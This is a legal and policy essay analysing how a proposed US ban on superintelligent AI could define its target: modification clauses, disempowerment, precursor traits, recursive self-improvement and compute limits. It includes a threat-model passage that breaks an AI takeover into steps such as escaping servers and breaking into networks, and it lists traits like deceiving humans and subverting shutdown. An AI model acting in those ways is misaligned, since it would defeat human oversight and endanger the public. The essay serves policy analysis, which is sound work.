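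California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, applies above 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning in the count. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, does much the same, adding the original training run to any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification" by the developer. A company therefore could not avoid the limit by splitting training into stages. If it used 9 × 10^25 operations for the first run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be over the limit.

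The House draft counts only changes made by "the developer of such model". If an outsider fine-tunes a released model, the computing used doesn't clearly count towards the original developer's total. The outsider might count as the developer of a new model, but the draft defines a frontier developer as a company that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. This would exempt hobbyists and small start-ups, although outsiders like these are the main reason for having a modification clause.

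The draft defines a "substantial modification" of a model as a significant change in how a company deploys it, one that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples include adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model and releasing its weights. The draft also defines "material modification", but that term refers to changes in a company's written safety framework.

The definition sensibly counts the release of weights, which changes who can alter the model. But it is partly circular, since a change counts only if it makes a risk assessment necessary, and the definition doesn't specify when that is. It also fits badly with the operation count, which treats fine-tuning as one kind of "substantial modification" even though the definition is about deployment. A company could probably cope with these flaws, because the draft relies mainly on published reports, outside audits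 and fines of up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A company in doubt could write one more assessment, but under a ban it would have to give up the model.

Like the European rule, the American rules count the computing a developer has used, and an accountant could check the total afterwards. None of these rules requires anyone to predict what a stranger could do with the model, so they give the sponsors little help with the hardest part of the clause.

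### A conversion test for models

The gun factors are more useful because ATF designed them for changes the buyer has not yet made. Each factor has a rough equivalent for AI.

| Factor in the gun rule | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| Time | Days from the start of the work to a modified system that passes the tests |
| Ease | How many steps can go wrong, and how often a first attempt succeeds |
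| Expertise | Whether a competent programmer could follow a public guide, or only a specialist could do it |
| Equipment | The number and type of chips, and whether anyone can rent them |
| Availability of parts | Training data, tools, programs that check answers, and other models to learn from |
| Expense | The cost of computing, data and staff at current prices |
| Scope | The cost of the change as a share of the cost of building from nothing |
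| Feasibility | Whether the change damages other abilities, leaving too few domains at the human level |

A model needs one more factor, which is whether the person making the change has the weights or only an interface.

The s1 experiment shows why a regulator would need all of these factors. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned their model in 26 minutes, about as long as ATF's beginner took to finish the gun, but they first had to prepare the training examples. Once they published their data and code, other people could skip that work.

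Anyone who asks ATF to classify a kit must include the templates, tools, instructions and marketing materials that the seller supplies, and ATF may take them into account. An unfinished receiver sold with a drilling guide could therefore count as a firearm when the same piece of metal sold alone might not. An AI regulator could similarly test a base model together with any training scripts, data and instructions that its developer released. A model released without them would be somewhat harder to modify to exceed the threshold, although outsiders might soon produce their own.

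A list of factors is harder to evade than a fixed budget. If the limit is $50,000, a developer can aim for a model that costs $51,000 to convert, but there is no such number to aim for when a judge weighs several factors together. For the same reason, the developer can't be sure which side of the line the model is on. The factors would suit licensing decisions, where a mistake means a delay or a redesign, and fixed limits would suit criminal cases.

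Congress could also give courts a benchmark, as the federal firearm definition does by naming the starter gun. The statute would name a familiar change to a model and cover any modification that takes no more effort. That change could be training a base model to follow instructions, which Davidson and colleagues estimated to cost about 0.31% as much as the original training. For a model that cost $200 million to train, the limit would be about $620,000. The percentage comes from older models, and developers now spend much more on post-training, so the statute would have to specify which version of instruction training it meant.

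### Where the gun comparison fails

Converting a gun has a clear end point, because a tester can pull the trigger and see whether it fires a bullet. To meet the definition of superintelligence, a modified model would have to pass tests in many domains, with disputes about the baseline and the margin in each one.

Gun conversion is also a known, repeatable process. If a skilled machinist estimates that a kit would take two weeks to finish, the estimate is probably about right, because people have been making guns for centuries. An AI engineer who estimates that it would take $5 million to make a model match the best human experts has no finished example to work from. A new technique might cut the cost to $50,000 next month, or it might be impossible with that model at any price.

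This objection depends on the human baseline. If "human" means the average adult, the strongest systems of 2026 probably meet the summary's definition already. A regulator could use them as finished examples and measure how much work it takes to bring a weaker model up to their level. The clause would then be about as workable as the gun rule, but it would ban products that people already use. A higher baseline would bring the ban closer to what the sponsors say they fear, but less is known about how to modify a model to reach it.

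Testing is also a problem because, if the new department's engineers succeeded in modifying a model into a superintelligence, they would have made what the law forbids. ATF's tester made one pistol in 21 minutes, and the agency could lock it in a cabinet. The sponsors believe that people may be unable to control a superintelligence, so they would hardly want the department to risk creating one every time a company applied for approval.

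The department could try the same changes on smaller models from the same family and estimate the effect on the large one. It could also modify separate copies of the large model, raising each to the human level in one domain, and delete them afterwards. A developer would have grounds to contest that result, because ten specialised copies wouldn't prove that one system could reach that level in every domain. With either method, the department would have to defend an estimate in court, whereas ATF had a working gun as evidence.

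### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process bars the government from punishing people under a law that is too vague. A criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and set standards clear enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Judges can strike down a law that fails either requirement.

The word "easily" probably wouldn't by itself make the clause too vague for a court to apply. The federal definition of a machine gun has long included the similar word "readily", and ATF notes that courts have repeatedly rejected claims that the definition is vague, including in a 1973 case, *United States v. Catanzaro*. ATF was defending its own rule, but half a century of cases is good evidence that judges can apply such a word.

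*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is more worrying for the sponsors. It concerned a law that set a minimum of 15 years in prison for some people caught with guns after three earlier convictions for violent felonies. Part of the definition of a violent felony covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Courts had to imagine the ordinary way of committing the earlier crime and decide whether that was risky enough, without considering what the defendant had done.

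The Supreme Court struck down that part of the law because it left judges unsure both how to estimate the risk of an imaginary crime and how much risk was too much. The Court added that laws applying a loose standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct are usually acceptable.

The modification clause combines two similar uncertainties. A court would have to imagine a change that nobody has made, estimate its effect, and compare the result with a human level that the summary doesn't define. The gun clause avoids both uncertainties because a tester can finish the kit and everyone knows what it means for a gun to fire.

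Prosecutors could reduce the problem by waiting until somebody had modified the model. Suppose a customer spent $30,000 on fine-tuning and the result exceeded people in most fields. A jury deciding whether the original model was easy to modify would then have a real modification to consider, just as the Supreme Court had the finished pistol. But the superintelligence would already exist, and the clause is mainly meant to let the government act before that happens.

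The government could also point to obvious cases, such as a model that needs only $20 of fine-tuning to outperform every expert. In *Johnson*, however, the Court refused to uphold a vague provision just because some crimes clearly fell within it. But courts have often held that people whose conduct a law clearly covers can't challenge it for being vague when applied to others. A company whose model fell just short of any plausible threshold would therefore have a weaker vagueness defence than one whose model was a doubtful case.

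Arbitrary enforcement may be the greater danger. If the law leaves the baseline and the list of domains open, a prosecutor can choose both after seeing a model's results. The government could charge a company that had criticised it by comparing the company's model with the average adult, and spare another company with an equally capable model by comparing that model with the best expert. Specifying a modification budget wouldn't prevent this. The shorter wording of 23 September, which has no modification clause, has the same weakness because it doesn't define the human level either.

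A judge who wanted to save the law could instead interpret it narrowly. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the defendant. The majority in *VanDerStok* didn't apply the rule, because they thought the text, context and structure of the Gun Control Act settled the case. A bare reference to "human cognitive performance" leaves much more open to interpretation, so a court applying lenity might decide that "human" means the best expert in each field and that "easily" means a few hours' work. The ban would survive, but it would apply much later than the sponsors may want.

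### What the defendant has to know

Most serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind. The bill's prison terms apply to reckless violations by "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals", according to Tom's Guide. The penalties may therefore not apply to ordinary engineers at an AI company, but could apply to a hobbyist with a downloaded model.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Staples v. United States* (1994) that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew about the features that made his rifle a machine gun, but not that he knew the law required him to register it. Harold Staples owned a rifle with altered parts that allowed it to fire automatically, but he claimed that it had never done so while he owned it. The offence carried up to ten years in prison, and the statute didn't mention any state of mind. One reason for the ruling was that many Americans own guns innocently.

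The bill specifies a state of mind, so a court wouldn't have to infer one, but it would still have to decide what the defendant must have been reckless about. If the court followed *Staples*, the defendant would have to have been reckless about the facts that make a system illegal. Under the modification clause, the relevant fact is that an easy change would bring the system up to the human level, which is much harder to know than whether a rifle fires automatically.

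The distinction between mistakes of fact and mistakes of law could produce odd results. An executive might know that a model outperforms 95% of adults in most fields but sincerely believe that "human" in the statute means the best expert. That is a mistake about the law, which usually isn't a defence. An executive who has never seen the results and has no idea how good the model is would be mistaken about the facts, which could be a defence. With the human baseline undefined, many honest mistakes would be about the law, so the mental-state requirement would protect developers less than it appears to.

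Recklessness also requires a substantial risk, and no fixed percentage counts as substantial. American courts generally weigh the size of the risk against the reasons for taking it. If a company's engineers think there is a 10% chance that $50,000 of fine-tuning would take a model over the threshold, a prosecutor could argue that 10% is substantial because the result could be a system nobody can control. The same argument might work at 1%. Nearly every company at the frontier would then be taking a reckless risk, because no one can rule out a 1% chance for a leading model.

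The rule could also discourage testing, because a company that finds a promising way to improve its model has created evidence against itself, while one that never looks can claim ignorance. Deliberately avoiding the tests might still show that the company's executives knew of the risk. The law could make the tests compulsory, with a separate penalty for skipping them, and protect companies that carry them out properly and pass.

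People who only hold a copy of a model need more protection. Reason reports that the bill forbids anyone to possess or fund a system with one of its listed precursor traits, so it covers more than the companies that build models. Someone who downloaded a popular model to translate text is in much the same position as an innocent gun owner. The government would struggle to prove that this person was reckless unless it had publicly announced that the model was easy to convert. An announcement would give people fair notice and a chance to delete their copies, but everyone else would also learn which model to look for.

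Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately in *VanDerStok* about the mental state that gun-law violations require. His concern applies to any law of this kind, since a seller can honestly misjudge whether a half-finished product is close enough to the finished one to be covered. A drafter could address this by requiring knowledge for prison sentences and using fines or licence conditions for lesser fault. The sponsors might object that recklessness is what they fear in AI companies. They could keep recklessness as the standard for companies and require knowledge only for private individuals.

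### Whether an agency could settle the test

Congress might address most of these difficulties by leaving some details to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department could publish a baseline, a list of domains and a modification budget, just as ATF published its factors. An advisory board of AI experts, which the September summary also proposes, could help keep them current.

How well this works depends on the statute. In 2024 the Supreme Court struck down another ATF rule, on bump stocks, which help a rifle fire rapidly, because the rule went further than the law behind it. That year it also ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Congressional Research Service concludes that disputes of this kind will generally depend on the exact words of the statute. If the act uses only the word "easily", a judge may disagree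 with the department's figure of $50,000 and substitute another reading.

The department would have stronger legal authority if Congress expressly told it to set the figure and gave it some guidance, such as a requirement to keep the last step out of reach of small groups. The department could then also cover developments that Congress hadn't foreseen. But a future administration could use the same power to raise the human baseline so far that the ban covered nothing, or to lower it so far that the ban covered ordinary office software. Congress could limit this by setting the baseline in the statute and leaving only the budget and the testing procedure to the department.

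Advance rulings would help individual companies. A gun maker can send ATF a sample and ask whether it counts as a firearm. AI companies would need the department's authorization to develop the most advanced models and its approval to deploy them, so the department could use the same process to rule on whether a model is too easy to modify. A company that honestly disclosed its results and received a favourable ruling could hardly be reckless for relying on it.

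A gun maker who submits a sample has usually made only an unfinished part. An AI company, however, would have to train the model before the department could test it, so if the ruling was unfavourable, the company would already have developed a banned system. The department could rule on the training plan instead, but it would have to forecast what the finished model could do. It would be fairer to protect a company that stopped training and reported the model as soon as tests showed it was near the threshold.

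Rulings can also go out of date. ATF's 2022 rule cancelled earlier decisions that certain unfinished frames and receivers were not firearms, and the agency could do this because the new rule could govern each later sale. If an AI company had already released a model's weights under a favourable ruling, there would be no later sale to stop. If someone then found a cheap way to convert the model, the department could withdraw the ruling and protect the company from punishment for the original release, but the copies would still be in circulation. The department would therefore need to leave a much larger margin when it first ruled on an open-weight model, based on what modification might cost several years later.

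## Other ways to draw the line: disempowerment, precursor traits and training compute

A modification clause is hard to apply mainly because it extends a comparison with humans that is already unclear. Sanders and Casar's bill also has criteria that don't rely on this comparison. It bans any system that could disempower humanity or that has any of six "precursor" traits. It pauses work on systems trained with a large amount of computing power, though companies could later apply for permission to build them.

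### The disempowerment clause

The summary of 3 September covers a system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", even if it is bad at everything else. The introduced bill seems to add destruction, since the Los Angeles Times and Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, both describe the clause as covering "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The addition closes a gap, because a system might be able to kill most people without being able to govern the survivors.

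This clause needs no list of domains and no human baseline. A system that could design a pathogen, order the materials and arrange its release would qualify even if it performed poorly in other domains, whereas a cross-domain threshold would miss it. But "plan and execute" excludes many dangerous tools. If a terrorist asks a model to design a virus and then makes it in a laboratory, the terrorist has done the planning and most of the execution. In a statement in the Orlando Advocate, Casar warns of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", but the clause fits only rogue AI well. The press release's looser phrase, "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", might also cover the model that designed the virus.

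The summary gives "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment. Plenty of ordinary software could undermine a government, for example by forging videos of officials or flooding an agency with fake complaints. A court might treat the example as enough on its own, without proof that humanity as a whole would lose power. The press release keeps "overthrowing" but drops "undermining", which removes most of this problem.

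A harder difficulty is that the ability to take power depends on a system's circumstances as well as its skills. Let D(S, e) be the chance that system S would succeed if it tried, in circumstances e. These include the number of copies running, their access to money and networks, and the strength of everyone's defences. A model on one disconnected computer has a D close to zero. The same model might have a much higher D if a company ran 100,000 copies and gave them its passwords. A precise clause would cover S if

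D(S, e) ≥ δ,

with both e and the minimum chance δ fixed in the statute. Without a fixed e, a government could make some models legal by repairing its own networks, or illegal by neglecting them. The value of δ is no easier to choose. Hardly anyone would accept a 50% chance of losing control of the world, but no test could tell a 1% chance from zero.

Nobody can safely test the whole ability, so a regulator would have to test parts of it separately and combine the results. Suppose a takeover needs six steps, such as escaping from a company's servers, raising money and breaking into key networks. A system that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would complete all six 26% of the time (0.8^6). At 90% for each step, the figure is 53%, so an error of ten percentage points in each test would double the estimate. These figures also depend on the steps being independent and the system getting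 one attempt at each. The chance of success would be higher if the system could try again, and much lower if its first failure alerted its owners.

The clause doesn't mention modification, so a developer could avoid it by removing one skill that is easy to restore. This loophole is narrower for the most capable systems. A model that could fine-tune a copy of itself to recover the missing skill arguably still has "sufficient capabilities", because the fine-tuning would be one more step in its plan. The loophole remains for models that would need a person to restore the skill.

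The clause describes what the sponsors fear better than any comparison with accountants and surgeons. But prosecutors could rarely use it as a criminal prohibition, because they could hardly prove the charge before a takeover and would be unable to bring it afterwards. It would be more useful as an instruction to the new department about which abilities to look for.

### The six precursor traits

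The bill counts a trait as a precursor if it "could lead to" superintelligence, and it names six, according to Reason. Reason and Roll Call name five of them between them:

- the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development"
- the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
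- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions.

The sixth may concern resistance to being switched off. The sponsors' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, names "subverting shutdown commands" and unauthorised cyberattacks as capabilities that the department should ensure are removed.

"Could lead to" and "can easily be modified" both cover systems that fall short of superintelligence today, but "could lead to" is much broader because it sets no limit on cost or difficulty. The modification clause covers S only if someone could turn S itself into a superintelligence for no more than the budget B. A trait "could lead to" superintelligence even if the route takes ten years and billions of dollars, and even if the eventual superintelligence is a different system that S helped to design.

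In another respect the precursor rule is easier to apply. Under a modification clause, a court has to forecast what would happen to each model. With a closed list of traits, Congress makes the forecast once, when it writes the list, and a court only has to decide whether the model has a listed trait. This advantage disappears if "could lead to" also covers unlisted traits, such as good general reasoning or a long memory, either of which could lead to superintelligence. The phrase would be more useful as an extra condition, so that a listed trait counts only when it could lead to superintelligence in the system at hand. That would exclude a poker program, which deceives humans when it bluffs but isn't expected to lead to superintelligence.

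Without such a condition, the list covers a lot of harmless software. Security firms use automated tools to break into their clients' computers with permission. An assistant that keeps notes about its user and acts differently because of them has in a sense modified its own functions. For years, engineers have used simple programs to search for the best training settings, which automates part of AI research.

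A definition based on this list would still need a modification clause, because a base model might show none of the six traits until someone post-trained it, and a developer could suppress a trait that a customer could easily restore. The word "capacity" helps somewhat, because a model that refuses to hack may still have the capacity to do it.

### Whether the list bans present systems

The magazine Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the models that leading laboratories build today. It cites a September press release in which the bill's sponsors said that AI models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits, and either one is enough for a model to be banned. Reason concedes that people could debate whether current models "greatly" accelerate research, but points out that the bill does not apply that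 qualifier to "automate".

Reason's point about hacking is hard to rebut, given the software flaws that Astra and Mythos have found and the July attack on Hugging Face. Its point about research is weaker, because the bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research and development, which could mean the whole process, and people still direct most of it. A press release is also weak evidence of what a statute means. The phrase "greatly accelerate" may support Reason's conclusion better, because it doesn't require the machines to work alone.

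According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. That answers the charge that the bill bans AI in general, but Reason's charge concerns the most advanced models, and Casar seems content with the bill's effect on those. In the press release, he said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The word "halt" implies that these capabilities exist or soon will. His phrase "instead of humans" suggests a narrower target than the bill's "greatly accelerate", which also covers AI that helps humans develop new AI.

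Other supporters defend the vagueness. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition for the bill, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for the view that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. It also argues that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a good reason to let a regulator intervene early when a system might be superintelligent, but a weaker reason to imprison people for building one, since a criminal law has to give fair notice of what it prohibits.

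If Reason is right, the bill's provisions also conflict. Companies could apply for charters to build advanced AI after the pause, but nearly every model advanced enough to need a charter would have a forbidden trait. The sponsors' best answer is that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company could go ahead once the trait was gone. That works for weapons design, where developers can filter the training data. But it is hard to see how anyone could remove the ability to speed up AI research from a model that is good at programming and mathematics.

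### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on "greatly accelerate" comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. METR interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

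METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that number very uncertain.

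These figures allow a rough estimate of AI's own effect. If Anthropic now moves at twice its earlier pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would move at 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80% share, the ends of METR's range give about 1.2 and 2.1. These estimates would be somewhat higher if AI had already contributed to the earlier pace. Anthropic's systems would probably fall short if a statute defined "greatly" as twice as fast, but would probably qualify if the threshold were 1.5 times as fast.

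Employees gave a far higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, though METR treated this as very weak evidence. People may have answered carelessly, but the two numbers don't necessarily conflict, because AI speeds up only some of the work. If it made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about half the time (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50). A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could therefore cite different speedups for the same company, 12 and 2, and both be accurate.

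METR also acknowledged reasons to doubt its estimate. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that full disclosure would show competitors how to go faster.

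A regulator that enforced a rule based on this trait would therefore need the power to demand evidence and a way to keep it secret. Anthropic invited METR in and could censor the result, and the researchers still disagreed among themselves about some of it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low.

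The acceleration is also company-wide, while the bill bans individual systems. Anthropic's pace depends on its staff, its chips and several models, so that pace alone doesn't show how much one model contributed. The Indian Express links the recent gains to unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The drafters were right to make the ban on systems with precursor traits cover internal deployment as well as public release, because a rule that applied only to products on sale would miss the systems most likely to be speeding up research.

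Measuring the trait in advance is harder. METR compared a year of results with earlier years, so it detected the acceleration only after much of it had happened. A regulator could give a new model research tasks before anyone used it, but success on short tasks wouldn't show how much the model would speed up a whole laboratory.

Experts also draw different conclusions from the same facts. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop about automated AI research, Toner, Beers and colleagues write that some observers see the growing use of AI in laboratories as a sign that fully automated research is coming, while others consider it a "mundane extension" of existing software. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. That is her reading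 of the policy and the report, but she knows the evidence well and was willing to apply the word "dramatic", which is no clearer than "greatly".

### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

This trait worries the sponsors so much because of recursive self-improvement. According to Common Dreams, Casar said on a press call in September that the bill targets it. If one generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation then builds the next in half the time, the whole series takes 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never exceeds 24. Real progress would run into limits, such as chip supply and the time experiments take. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times and had little confidence in the conclusion. The thezvi post extrapolates to full self-improvement in under a year, which is a lot to infer from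 one estimate with such a wide range.

Casar's post "Ban RSI" appeared the day after METR's report. His "skinny bill" would forbid recursive self-improvement "until we have better control on the situation", he said in an interview that Reason cites. Similarly, the Human Control Over AI Act planned by Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also describes the ban as temporary.

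A narrow bill avoids the human baseline and the breadth rule, but it still needs a definition. When the interviewer asked Casar how his ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. Reason notes that this bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Existing descriptions of the term differ widely. The Indian Express describes it as a system designing and developing its successor without any human intervention, so a company could escape that definition by having one engineer approve each step. Reason describes it as AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, with no condition about humans. Depending on how much help counts as designing, that description could cover much of what Anthropic does now.

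A drafter might do better to regulate developers' conduct. For example, a law could forbid a company from starting a large training run unless named employees had reviewed the plan, understood the changes from the previous model and signed a record of their decision. An inspector could check the records and question the employees. A court could then judge what the company did, without having to imagine a future system. However, employees can sign the record when they barely understand the plan, especially if a rival company is moving faster.

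A ban of this kind would apply to AI research systems long before they matched humans in other fields, while a cross-domain threshold would miss them. It would not cover a dangerous system that people had built by ordinary means. It would also only partly remove the need for a modification clause. Anyone who had an AI upgrade a model autonomously would break the law directly, whoever had made the model, but a customer who fine-tuned it by hand would not.

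### Limits on training compute

The bill's pause would begin immediately and apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, as Stan reports from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. This is the only criterion in the bill that a company can calculate before training starts.

A common rule of thumb for language models puts training compute at

C ≈ 6 × N × T,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and T is the number of tokens in the training text. Amazon's Ergo uses 55 billion parameters per token, so it would reach 10^25 operations after about 30 trillion tokens. If an NVIDIA H100 chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would take about 29 days. At $3 per chip-hour, the bill would be around $21 million. An inspector could notice a project of that size, and no one would have to build a dangerous system to find out whether the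 rule applied.

Compute is convenient to measure, but it reflects the size of the training effort and only indirectly what the resulting model can do. A very large video generator might exceed the limit without threatening human control of the world, while a small model trained mainly on biology or hacking could be dangerous and stay far below it. Training limits also don't cover what happens after training, so a company could run a million copies of a legal model or let each one reason for hours.

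METR's findings show a risk of relying on compute alone. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast without any matching acceleration in training compute. A legislator who set a compute limit in 2025 by projecting the earlier relationship between compute and ability would by now have allowed much more capable systems than expected.

A compute limit can take over some of the work of a modification clause by leaving a margin, like the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues suggest. The limit also has to fall over time if better methods cut the compute needed for any given ability by a factor of g each year. If C* is the training compute that a dangerous system needs today and G is the compute-equivalent gain from easy modifications, the limit after t years should be

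L(t) = C* / (G × g^t).

If C* is 10^27, G is 20 and g is 3, the limit starts at 5 × 10^25. After three years it has to fall to about 1.9 × 10^24, well below the bill's 10^25. After ten years it is about 8.5 × 10^20, which a single H100 could reach in 25 days, so the government would have to monitor individual chips as well as large data centers. The three inputs are assumptions and g may fall, but any steady improvement in methods would eventually push the limit that low. Compute therefore suits a temporary pause much better than a permanent ban, because over time a fixed limit would stop protecting the public and a falling one would come to cover everyone with a good computer.

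Lower limits are one way to gain time. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a draft international agreement that reportedly sets its limits below the bill's 10^25. Lowering a limit by a factor of ten would gain about two years at the assumed rate of improvement (3^2.1 ≈ 10). It would also cover many more companies and research groups, most of them nowhere near superintelligence.

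A compute threshold is especially useful between countries that distrust one another. Foreign inspectors could count chips and check electricity use without seeing a model's weights, whereas they would need access to the model to test its abilities. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

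Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported in TIME that the American bill and a British one both seek to ban superintelligent AI, amid fears that powerful systems could escape human control. The two countries could still define superintelligence differently. If one banned systems that match humans and the other banned only systems that could escape control, a laboratory could move a human-level project from the first country to the second. A joint compute limit would be easier to align, since 10^25 means the same thing in both countries.

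### The approaches side by side

These ways of drawing the line would cover different models. A hypothetical small system, trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, might do AI research better than most specialists but little else. The precursor rule would cover it, but the compute limit and the cross-domain threshold wouldn't. The pause would cover a hypothetical video generator trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, but nothing else in the bill clearly would. The disempowerment clause probably covers neither model, though nobody could be sure about the research system.

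| Approach | What it adds to a cross-domain threshold | What it may cover wrongly | Testing before the danger exists | Need for a modification clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain threshold | (the comparison case) | Products already on sale, if the human baseline is low | Possible in each domain, but open to dispute | Yes |
| Threshold with a modification clause | Systems a cheap step below the level | Systems that nobody would ever convert | Only by estimating changes nobody has made | Already included |
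| Disempowerment clause | Narrow systems able to take power or kill most people | Propaganda and forgery tools, if "undermining" a government is enough | Only for separate steps of a takeover | Yes, except where a system could restore its own missing skills |
| Precursor traits | Narrow systems for AI research, hacking or weapons design | Security tools, game programs and programming assistants | Possible for most traits; research acceleration shows up late | Yes, for base models and suppressed traits |
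| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Automated AI research, however narrow the system | Ordinary programming help, if the definition is loose | Possible by inspecting how a company works | Less, but changes made by people remain outside it |
| Training compute limit | Any model trained on a large enough scale | Large but harmless models | Possible before training begins | Little, if the limit leaves a margin and falls over time |
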